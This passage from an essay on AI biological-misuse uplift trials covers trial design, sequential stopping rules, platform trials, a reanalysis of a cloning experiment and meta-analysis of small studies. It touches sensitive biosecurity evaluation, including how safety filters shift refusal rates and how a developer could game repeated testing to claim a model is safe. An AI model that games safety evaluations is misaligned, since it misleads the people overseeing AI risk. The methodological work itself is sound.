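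SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures how large such changes can be. SecureBio repeatedly gives deployed models the same set of hazardous, benign and borderline biology prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and borderline prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. In an earlier rerun, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%. SecureBio attributes both changes to filters around the models rather than the models themselves.

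Active Site avoided most of this problem by using models without safety filters. For other studies, practitioners want AI companies to guarantee a fixed model version throughout a study, label every model and configuration, and give researchers secure access to stored copies. A stored copy has to include the filters, hidden instructions and tools as well as the model.

A long trial of a single model version may give a precise result for a system that few people still use by the time the trial ends. A reasonable compromise is to keep each participant on one version throughout and give newer versions to people who enrol later. This requires researchers to enrol people in stages, which also lets them look at the results before everyone has finished.

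### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

Suppose an AI system provides no uplift, and researchers run a one-sided test at the 5% level each time another batch of participants finishes. They stop and declare an effect as soon as one test is significant.

| Equally spaced looks at the data | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 21% |

Each look at the data is another opportunity for the gap to cross the threshold by chance. Five separate experiments would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The false-alarm rate rises more slowly with repeated looks at one trial, because each look includes all the earlier data. But it rises with every look, so a team that could keep recruiting and testing forever would eventually get a significant result even if the chatbot had no effect.

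A developer who wants a reassuring result can also exploit repeated testing. Suppose the true uplift is exactly at the margin, and the developer runs a non-inferiority test after each of five batches, stopping as soon as the model passes. The chance of wrongly declaring the model safe is then 13% instead of 5%.

### Two looks, at 25 and 50 people per arm

Group-sequential designs allow early looks at the data by making each test stricter. With two equally spaced looks, the Pocock boundary uses a threshold of 1.875 standard errors at both, instead of the 1.645 used for a single test. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary uses 2.37 at the first look and 1.68 at the second. Both keep the overall one-sided false-alarm rate at 5%.

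A trial with 50 people per arm and a single one-sided test has 80% power to detect an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations. Researchers could add an early look at the results after 25 people per arm, using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. They would stop and declare uplift if the AI arm leads by more than 2.37 standard errors, and stop without declaring it if the AI arm isn't ahead. Otherwise they would recruit the remaining 25 people per arm. This plan has about 79% power, so the early look reduces power by only about one percentage point.

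| True uplift (standard deviations) | Chance of stopping at the first look | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 75 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 56 |

The single-look trial always uses 100 people, so the expected reduction is 25 participants if there is no uplift and 16 if the uplift is 0.5. This reduction is worthwhile for studies that rely on scarce experts or expose people to dangerous information.

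Stopping an uplift study early because an effect looks unlikely produces a weak safety claim, which matters particularly in misuse testing. If the trial stops because the two arms have equal averages at the first look, the upper end of the ordinary 90% interval is 0.47 standard deviations. If it had continued and still found no gap, the upper end would have been 0.33. Stopping for this reason is sensible in a drug trial, where the company simply abandons the drug. But a developer that wants to claim safety should stop early only if the uplift is convincingly below a margin, using a stricter threshold for that test too.

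Stopping early for a positive result exaggerates the estimated effect. To cross the first stopping boundary, the observed gap must be at least 0.67 standard deviations, a third larger than the true uplift of 0.5.

Group-sequential boundaries assume that researchers know in advance when they will look at the data, but alpha spending relaxes this. The researchers decide beforehand how much of the 5% false-positive rate they may use by the time any given share of the data is in, for example in direct proportion to that share. If a new model comes out when 40% of participants have finished, they can look then and declare an effect if the p-value is below 0.02. That leaves 3% for the final test, where the p-value threshold is about 0.038 rather than 0.03 because the two tests share data. Researchers can schedule a look because a new model has been released, but not because the results so far are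 promising.

### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

Researchers who want to check the results after every participant and stop whenever they like can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. An ordinary 95% interval offers that guarantee only for a single planned look at the data.

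One common version uses a likelihood ratio. For each possible value of the true effect, the analyst compares how well that value predicts the data with how well a spread of other values does. If the value is correct, the ratio in favour of the alternatives has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20, however long the trial runs. The interval keeps every value for which the ratio is still below 20. For the gap between two averages, this gives:

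half-width = s × √((1 + s²/τ²) × [2 × ln(20) + ln(1 + τ²/s²)])

Here s is the standard error of the gap so far, and τ is the typical effect size the researchers expect, which they choose beforehand. A poor choice of τ widens the intervals but doesn't invalidate them.

With τ at half a standard deviation and between 25 and 100 people per arm, the half-width is about 3.0 to 3.1 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. In the invented study of 50 volunteers, the 95% interval would run from about −8 to 28 points instead of −1 to 21. Matching the precision of an ordinary interval takes around 2.4 times as many people. That is a large increase for a small study that could have planned two or three looks at the data instead. This kind of interval makes more sense for a trial with no planned end.

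### Response-adaptive allocation

In response-adaptive allocation, researchers use early results to decide how many later participants go to each arm. Medical researchers sometimes do this so that more patients get the treatment that seems to work. That reason doesn't apply to uplift studies, because participants don't benefit from being assigned to the more dangerous chatbot.

With only two arms, adaptive assignment usually also reduces power. A trial with 80 people in one arm and 20 in the other estimates the difference between the arms about as precisely as a trial with 64 people split evenly. Adaptive assignment is more useful when a trial compares several AI models and the main question is how much uplift the most dangerous one provides, because researchers can stop assigning people to clearly weaker models.

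Changing the share of participants assigned to each arm mid-trial can also create false uplift if later recruits perform better than earlier ones. Suppose the AI system has no effect, and 20% of the first 50 recruits succeed compared with 40% of the next 50, perhaps because tips about the task have spread. The researchers split the first group evenly, then put 40 of the second group in the AI arm and ten in the internet-only arm. Overall, 32% of the AI arm succeeds, compared with 26% of the internet-only arm. Comparing the arms within each group of recruits removes this bias.

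### Platform trials and the shared control group

A platform trial tests several AI models against the same internet-only arm. Researchers add new models as arms when they come out and drop older ones. Testing four models in separate trials with 50 people per arm would take 400 people, while sharing one internet-only arm of 50 would take 250. Because every comparison uses the shared arm, making it larger allows the AI arms to be smaller. With 75 people in the shared arm and about 38 in each AI arm, the comparisons are as precise as before, but the total falls to about 227.

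Sharing the internet-only arm also carries any error in that arm into every comparison. If its participants happen to be unusually weak, all four models look more dangerous than they are. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, four one-sided tests at the 5% level against a shared arm of equal size have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

Righetti notes that once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another AI model is straightforward. That is true if the aim is to measure the effect of access to all the models together, as Active Site did. But to compare the models, Active Site would have had to divide its 77 AI users into groups, leaving about 19 people for each of four models.

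Reusing internet-only participants who took part before a new model was added appears to save the most, but it is risky because the comparison group also changes over time. Participants without AI access in the study may have learned better ways of working from AI elsewhere, and the internet increasingly includes AI. Hong and colleagues, for instance, had to block AI summaries in search results.

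Suppose an analyst compares a new arm of 50 AI users with 50 internet-only participants recruited at the same time, then adds 100 internet-only participants from the previous year. The standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.16 standard deviations. But if internet-only participants have improved by 0.3 standard deviations since then, the estimated uplift is 0.2 standard deviations too high, and a useless model triggers a false alarm 34% of the time. The old data increase the average error if performance has changed by more than about 0.17 standard deviations.

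Analysts can use arms that ran in both periods to estimate the change over time and subtract it. This assumes every arm changed by the same amount. Growing skill with AI breaks that assumption because it mostly helps people in the AI arms. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that even the same group of people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with chatbots.

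Researchers can avoid the problem by testing an old model and a new one at the same time, with people randomly assigned to one or the other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this, giving participants eight hours of active work to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they got there 1.8 times as fast. The same design would suit studies of misuse, although this task was unrelated to it.

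Without an internet-only arm, though, such a trial measures only the new model's extra uplift over the old one. Adding that to an earlier trial's estimate of the old model's uplift gives the total, but with more error than either estimate alone. If each has a standard error of 0.20, the total has a standard error of 0.28.

### When everyone enrols before the first results

Early stopping reduces the number of participants only if researchers are still recruiting. Active Site enrolled everyone at once, so an early look at the data could have shortened the trial by a few sessions but not reduced the number of recruits. By then, the researchers had also paid for most of the preparation.

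Even with staggered enrolment, an interim analysis may come too late to reduce the number of people recruited. Suppose a trial enrols ten people a week until it has 100, and each person needs eight weeks to finish. An interim analysis of the first 50 has to wait until week 13, three weeks after the last person enrolled. If each person needs only two days to write a plan, the same analysis can take place in week six, with half the recruits still to come. Sequential designs are therefore best suited to short written tasks and least useful for laboratory trials, which are the most expensive.

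Stopping rules also don't shorten the six months between Active Site's last session and its publication. Faster analysis and confidential early reports to AI companies and governments would probably have done more than any stopping rule to keep the result current.

### Trials twice a year, or without a break

No one can run a large trial for every release, so Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year. Each would test several models together and check whether the benchmarks used between trials still predict what people can do. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

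The delays would still be long at Active Site's pace. If a model were released the day after one trial began, the next trial would start six months later. Laboratory work would take another two months and publication six more, so the result would appear about 14 months after the model's release. If the researchers reported within a month of the last session, the delay would be about nine months.

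In a footnote, Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting and observe how new participants perform as new models come out. This design is close to a platform trial, and confidence sequences would let people read the results at any time.

A continuous trial would give more current but less precise results. Two trials a year of Active Site's size would use about 306 people. If a continuous trial spread them evenly over a year and a new model arrived every two months, each model would get 51 people, or about 25 per arm. For an outcome measured as a score, the one-sided minimum detectable effect would be 0.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for each of the twice-yearly trials. Sharing internet-only participants between neighbouring models would recover some of the lost precision. Twice-yearly trials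 seem better for now, because a continuous trial with this few people could keep producing current results that are too imprecise to act on.

### How quickly the 2025 result went out of date

In a November 2026 reanalysis of Active Site's result, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that only 29 of the 60 AI users who requested cloning materials had a workable plan. The others failed to choose the right materials and method, a planning step that needs no laboratory skill and where Rodriguez's team had expected chatbots to be particularly useful. This finding challenges some readers' interpretation of Active Site's result as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier for novices.

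The original coding had put the number at 56 because many participants requested several options, including the right ones. Participants' notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt and four more chose the wrong method. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice.

The recount raises the apparent success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% (12 of 56 people) to 41% (12 of 29, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%). Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the true rate "could be as high as" 41%, because some people with a wrong plan might have failed in the laboratory even with a workable one. People who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful than the rest.

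The 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes. Suppose better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would then have completed the cloning task. In the actual trial, 16% of the AI arm and 18% of the internet-only arm completed it. Even under this optimistic projection, a repeat of the trial would have only about a 55% chance of detecting the difference between the two arms with Fisher's test.

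Better advice can still be unreliable. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests whether models can design complete cloning experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required developing a protocol, and 14 of the 50 tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, with errors that only someone who already understood the experiment would notice, so a novice may be unable to tell which of ten attempts is the good one. These tasks are probably harder than choosing from a supplied list, so the benchmark doesn't contradict the reanalysis, but it makes a jump to 32% less likely.

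Some of the trial's results will stay useful longer than others. The upper limits on uplift went out of date first, because a limit measured with mid-2025 models is weak evidence about models that no longer make the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A finding of large uplift would have stayed useful longer, since later models are unlikely to be less capable. The internet-only base rate and the evidence about how well novices carry out a sound plan should also go out of date more slowly.

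This doesn't give the upper limit a fixed expiry date, but researchers could easily check whether it still holds. They could give each new model the questions that participants asked when they got stuck, including the badly worded ones. If the new model gives correct advice where the old one failed, policymakers should stop relying on the old upper limit, and researchers would have a good reason to start the next trial early.

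## Can small uplift studies be pooled?

Most published uplift trials on biology are too small to detect a moderate effect, but together they have involved more than 400 people. Meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies into one estimate. If the trials all measured roughly the same effect, pooling them would be far cheaper than running another large trial.

### How a meta-analysis works

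A simple average would count a ten-person trial as much as one with 153 people. Meta-analysts instead weight each study by its precision:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

A study with a standard error of 0.2 gets four times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.4. The standard error of the pooled effect is one divided by the square root of the total weight.

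The fixed-effect model uses these weights and assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so the results differ only by chance. This assumption is plausible for close copies of one experiment. For example, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used the model to combine two of its own experiments, which had the same comparison and outcome.

The random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between studies, with a standard deviation of τ. Each study's weight becomes 1 / (standard error² + τ²). When τ is large relative to the standard errors, the weights are nearly equal, because even a very large study measures the effect in only one setting.

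The pooled effect is then an average of different true effects, and its confidence interval covers only that average. A prediction interval gives a range for the true effect in a new study:

prediction interval = pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + standard error of the pooled effect²)

Here t comes from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom usually equal to the number of studies minus two. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs something closer to the prediction interval, because the new model will have its own true effect.

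### Four published trials on one scale

Some trials report success rates and others report average scores, so pooling them requires a common scale. The usual conversion is:

standardized effect = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio)

The conversion assumes that people pass when an underlying skill exceeds some level, and that this skill follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The standard error converts in the same way.

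Four trials have enough published data to be pooled. The average gains that OpenAI and Anthropic reported can't be standardized without the spread of individual scores, which their reports omit or leave unclear. The Esvelt trial had only two people in its comparison group, so it would get about 2% of the weight in a fixed-effect analysis.

| Trial | Result, AI v. internet-only | Standardized effect | Standard error | Weight, fixed | Weight, random |
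|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 4 of 77 v. 5 of 76 | −0.14 | 0.38 | 10% | 27% |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 3 of 5 v. 2 of 5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 3% | 14% |
| Mouton and colleagues | 3.30 v. 3.52 points | −0.25 | 0.52 | 5% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Odds ratio of 4.16 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 81% | 40% |

The fixed-effect average is 0.63 standard deviations (95% interval 0.39 to 0.86). This is weaker evidence of uplift than it looks, because 81% of the weight comes from one study, in which ten people answered most of the questions.

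The results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. If we measure each trial's distance from the average in standard errors and add up the squares, the total is 8.3. It would average about 3 if all four true effects were equal. I², the estimated share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies, is (8.3 − 3)/8.3, or 64%. A standard estimator (DerSimonian–Laird) gives τ = 0.49.

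With that τ, the random-effects average falls to 0.29, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.92. The prediction interval runs from −2.2 to 2.8, which includes almost any effect an AI system could plausibly have. The same four trials therefore give either strong evidence of uplift or almost none, depending on whether the analyst assumes a single true effect, which is hard to defend for such different trials.

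### How much the effects of AI assistance vary

Other fields have many more studies to pool. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61). The interval is narrow, but I² is 93%, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular task.

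I² is a share, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) also published an estimate of τ² in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. They pooled 16 estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) with a τ² of 0.22, so τ is about 0.47. That gives a prediction interval from about −0.7 to 1.4. If true effects follow a bell curve, AI would make programmers less productive in about one new setting in four.

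Much of the variation depended on where the programmers worked. The average effect was 0.73 in controlled experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The overall average of 0.33 doesn't describe any of these settings well. Uplift trials are also controlled experiments, so a similar gap between trials and real use is possible, though programming for an employer is very different from attempted misuse.

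### Why a handful of trials can't measure that variation

With 16 estimates, τ is uncertain, and with three to six it is little more than a guess. Suppose the true effects vary with a τ of 0.3, and every trial has 25 people per arm.

| Number of trials | Chance of estimating τ as zero | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 0 to 0.74 |
| 4 | 30% | 0 to 0.67 |
| 6 | 20% | 0 to 0.60 |
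| 20 | 3% | 0 to 0.46 |

When the estimated variance between trials is zero, the random-effects model gives the same result as the fixed-effect model. An analyst can therefore choose the right model and still get an interval that is much too narrow. If three equally precise trials differ mainly because their true effects differ, the ordinary 95% interval contains the average effect only about 81% of the time, rising to about 89% with six trials.

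The Hartung–Knapp adjustment corrects most of this. It rescales the standard error according to how scattered the results are and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution, which is 3.18 for four trials. In the example above, the interval widens from (−0.35 to 0.92) to (−0.55 to 1.12). When results happen to agree closely, the rescaling can shrink the standard error too much, so some analysts don't let it fall below its original value. With that limit, the interval in the example would be −0.74 to 1.31.

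With two trials, the multiplier is 12.7, and the adjusted interval is usually too wide to be useful. A Bayesian prior for τ, based on evidence from other fields, is a compromise. It could be centred on Maier and colleagues' estimate of 0.47. That estimate comes from programming, which is an imperfect guide to biology, but 0.47 is a more believable value for τ than zero.

### Separating laboratory and written tasks

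The four trials include two kinds of work, so the table pools the two laboratory trials separately from the two trials of written or computer-based tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* argues that the trials by Hong and Zhang measure different things, since one tests physical execution and the other tests knowledge and reasoning. The last column fixes τ at 0.47, as a crude stand-in for a full Bayesian analysis.

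| Trials | Fixed effect | Random effects with τ = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | −0.01 (−0.67 to 0.65) | 0.06 (−0.91 to 1.02) |
| Written or computer-based | 0.72 (0.46 to 0.98) | 0.45 (−0.34 to 1.23) |
| Difference | 0.73 (0.02 to 1.44) | 0.39 (−0.85 to 1.64) |

In the fixed-effect column, AI appears to help with written work but not in the laboratory, and the difference is barely significant. When the analysis allows for ordinary variation between studies, the difference could easily be due to chance. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the laboratory pair alone would run from −3.1 to 3.1. A real gap between the two kinds of task seems likely for other reasons, such as the manual skill laboratory work requires, but four trials are too few to establish it.

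The choice of outcome matters at least as much as the choice of model. The laboratory estimate above uses the primary outcome from Hong and colleagues, but a meta-analyst could reasonably use one of their individual tasks instead, such as molecular cloning, which most closely resembles the Los Alamos task.

| Outcome from Hong and colleagues | Pooled odds ratio with Los Alamos | 95% interval (fixed effect) |
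|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.99 | 0.30 to 3.3 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.91 | 0.41 to 2.0 |
| Cell culture | 1.8 | 0.96 to 3.4 |

The Los Alamos trial also has three possible outcomes, but the choice among them matters less because the trial has little weight. Using success on the first attempt would change the first row from 0.99 to 1.14. Anyone who pools these trials now already knows the results, so the best protection is to report every reasonable choice. For future trials, meta-analysts could register their choice before the results come out.

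### Why counting significant results misleads

Readers who don't run a meta-analysis often count how many trials found an effect and how many didn't, then side with the majority, a method statisticians call vote counting.

Suppose a chatbot raises scores by half a standard deviation, and five teams each test it with 25 people per arm. Each trial has a 41% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test. The chance that most of the five are non-significant is about 67%, so a vote count would usually conclude that the chatbot doesn't help. Adding more such trials makes this error more likely, and with 50 the chance rises to about 87%. A fixed-effect meta-analysis of the same five trials would detect the uplift about 98% of the time.

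A 2026 narrative review of 11 biological uplift trials makes a version of this mistake. It marks each trial with an arrow for the direction of the effect and an asterisk for significance. It concludes from the non-significant results of the Active Site and Los Alamos trials that any uplift for novices in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous, even though it acknowledges that both were underpowered.

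If AI access had doubled the odds of success in both trials, there would still have been about a 75% chance that neither result was significant. If it had tripled the odds, the chance would have been about 40%. The pooled interval for the two primary results extends to an odds ratio of 3.3, so it doesn't rule out a tripling either. To conclude that uplift is too small to be dangerous, the review would have needed to set a margin for dangerous uplift and show that the interval's upper limit was below it.

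### The case against pooling

The most basic objection to pooling is that these trials estimate different effects. The AI systems ranged from RAND's 2023 chatbots, which sometimes refused requests, to Active Site's unfiltered 2025 models, and the participants ranged from undergraduates to researchers. A pooled average would therefore not describe the effect of any actual system on any actual group of people.

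The comparison groups differ too. Paskov and colleagues found that some uplift studies restrict the control group to basic internet searches, while others give it access to human experts or other software. At Los Alamos, an expert's help probably raised the success rate of the internet-only arm. "Uplift over the internet" therefore means different things in different trials, even when the formula is the same.

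A pooled analysis can also miss trials that are never published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine had been published, four were under review and three were not expected to be published because of proprietary or security concerns. The studies covered several fields, and only six focused on biology, so the unpublished share of misuse trials could be higher or lower.

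In most sciences, non-significant results tend to go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. For misuse trials, the published average could be too high or too low, because a team might also withhold an alarming result that would tell attackers what works, and a developer might have commercial reasons to keep such a result private. Suppose 13 available trials have an average uplift of 0.30 and three more are missing. The average across all 16 would be 0.41 if the missing trials average 0.90, and 0.24 if they average zero.

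Meta-analysts look for missing studies by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. Both of the large meta-analyses above found this pattern. A standard correction estimated that no studies were missing from either, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone caution that some may still be missing. With six trials, these checks have almost no power. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also excluded preprints and technical reports, a rule that would have removed most of the evidence on biological misuse.

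Paskov and colleagues want policy to rest on several studies with complementary designs, which doesn't require averaging their results. For example, a reader can learn from one trial that novices struggle with cloning and from another that chatbots help novices answer written questions.

### Explaining the differences instead of averaging them

Supporters of pooling can reply that differences between trials are something to model. In a meta-regression, the analyst predicts each study's effect from its characteristics:

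expected effect = a + b × (model capability or release date)

This could turn the biggest obstacle, that every trial tests a different model, into information about how uplift grows. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that AI helped people more on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people alone, which suggests that capability matters. Maier and colleagues saw no rise in the pooled effect as they added newer studies from 2022 to 2025, but a running average is slow to show a trend because each new estimate is averaged with all the earlier ones.

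Six small trials are too few for a meta-regression on date. If they had 25 people per arm and came out every six months, with a τ of 0.3 around the trend, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 0.7 standard deviations a year. Date is also confounded with other changes. The earliest biological trials used written tasks and the laboratory trials came later, so a trend found by regressing on date alone could be due to the change in tasks rather than a change in models.

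Pooling the participants' individual data would remove some of the differences between trials that come from how each was analyzed. Analysts could define success the same way in every trial, treat dropouts consistently and adjust for the same baseline skills. They could also use methods suited to very small counts. Los Alamos has already published each person's results for each day. For more sensitive trials, a government institute could hold the data and publish only the pooled results, which fits the tiered access that practitioners proposed to Paskov and colleagues. But if the trials used different tasks, they will still have measured different effects, even with individual data.

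Shared tasks deal with that problem more directly. Practitioners suggested that a consortium develop a common library, so that no single team bears the full cost. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also raises the possibility of a consortium for large trials. In the meantime, clearer labels would help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing each trial by its AI system, outcome, population and comparison condition. This would let readers see which trials are similar enough to combine.

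Suppose six teams each run a trial with 25 people per arm. If they use different tasks and τ is 0.47, the smallest average effect the pooled estimate can reliably detect is about 0.63 standard deviations, even if the analyst knows τ exactly. If a shared task and a common comparison condition cut τ to 0.1, the minimum detectable effect falls to 0.34. Getting the same precision with different tasks would take about 20 trials of this size.

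A shared task is useful only while it stays secret. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public test sets posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early. A flawed shared task would also bias every trial in the same direction, and the trials' close agreement would make the error harder to notice. Teams could reduce that risk if each ran one common task and one of its own.
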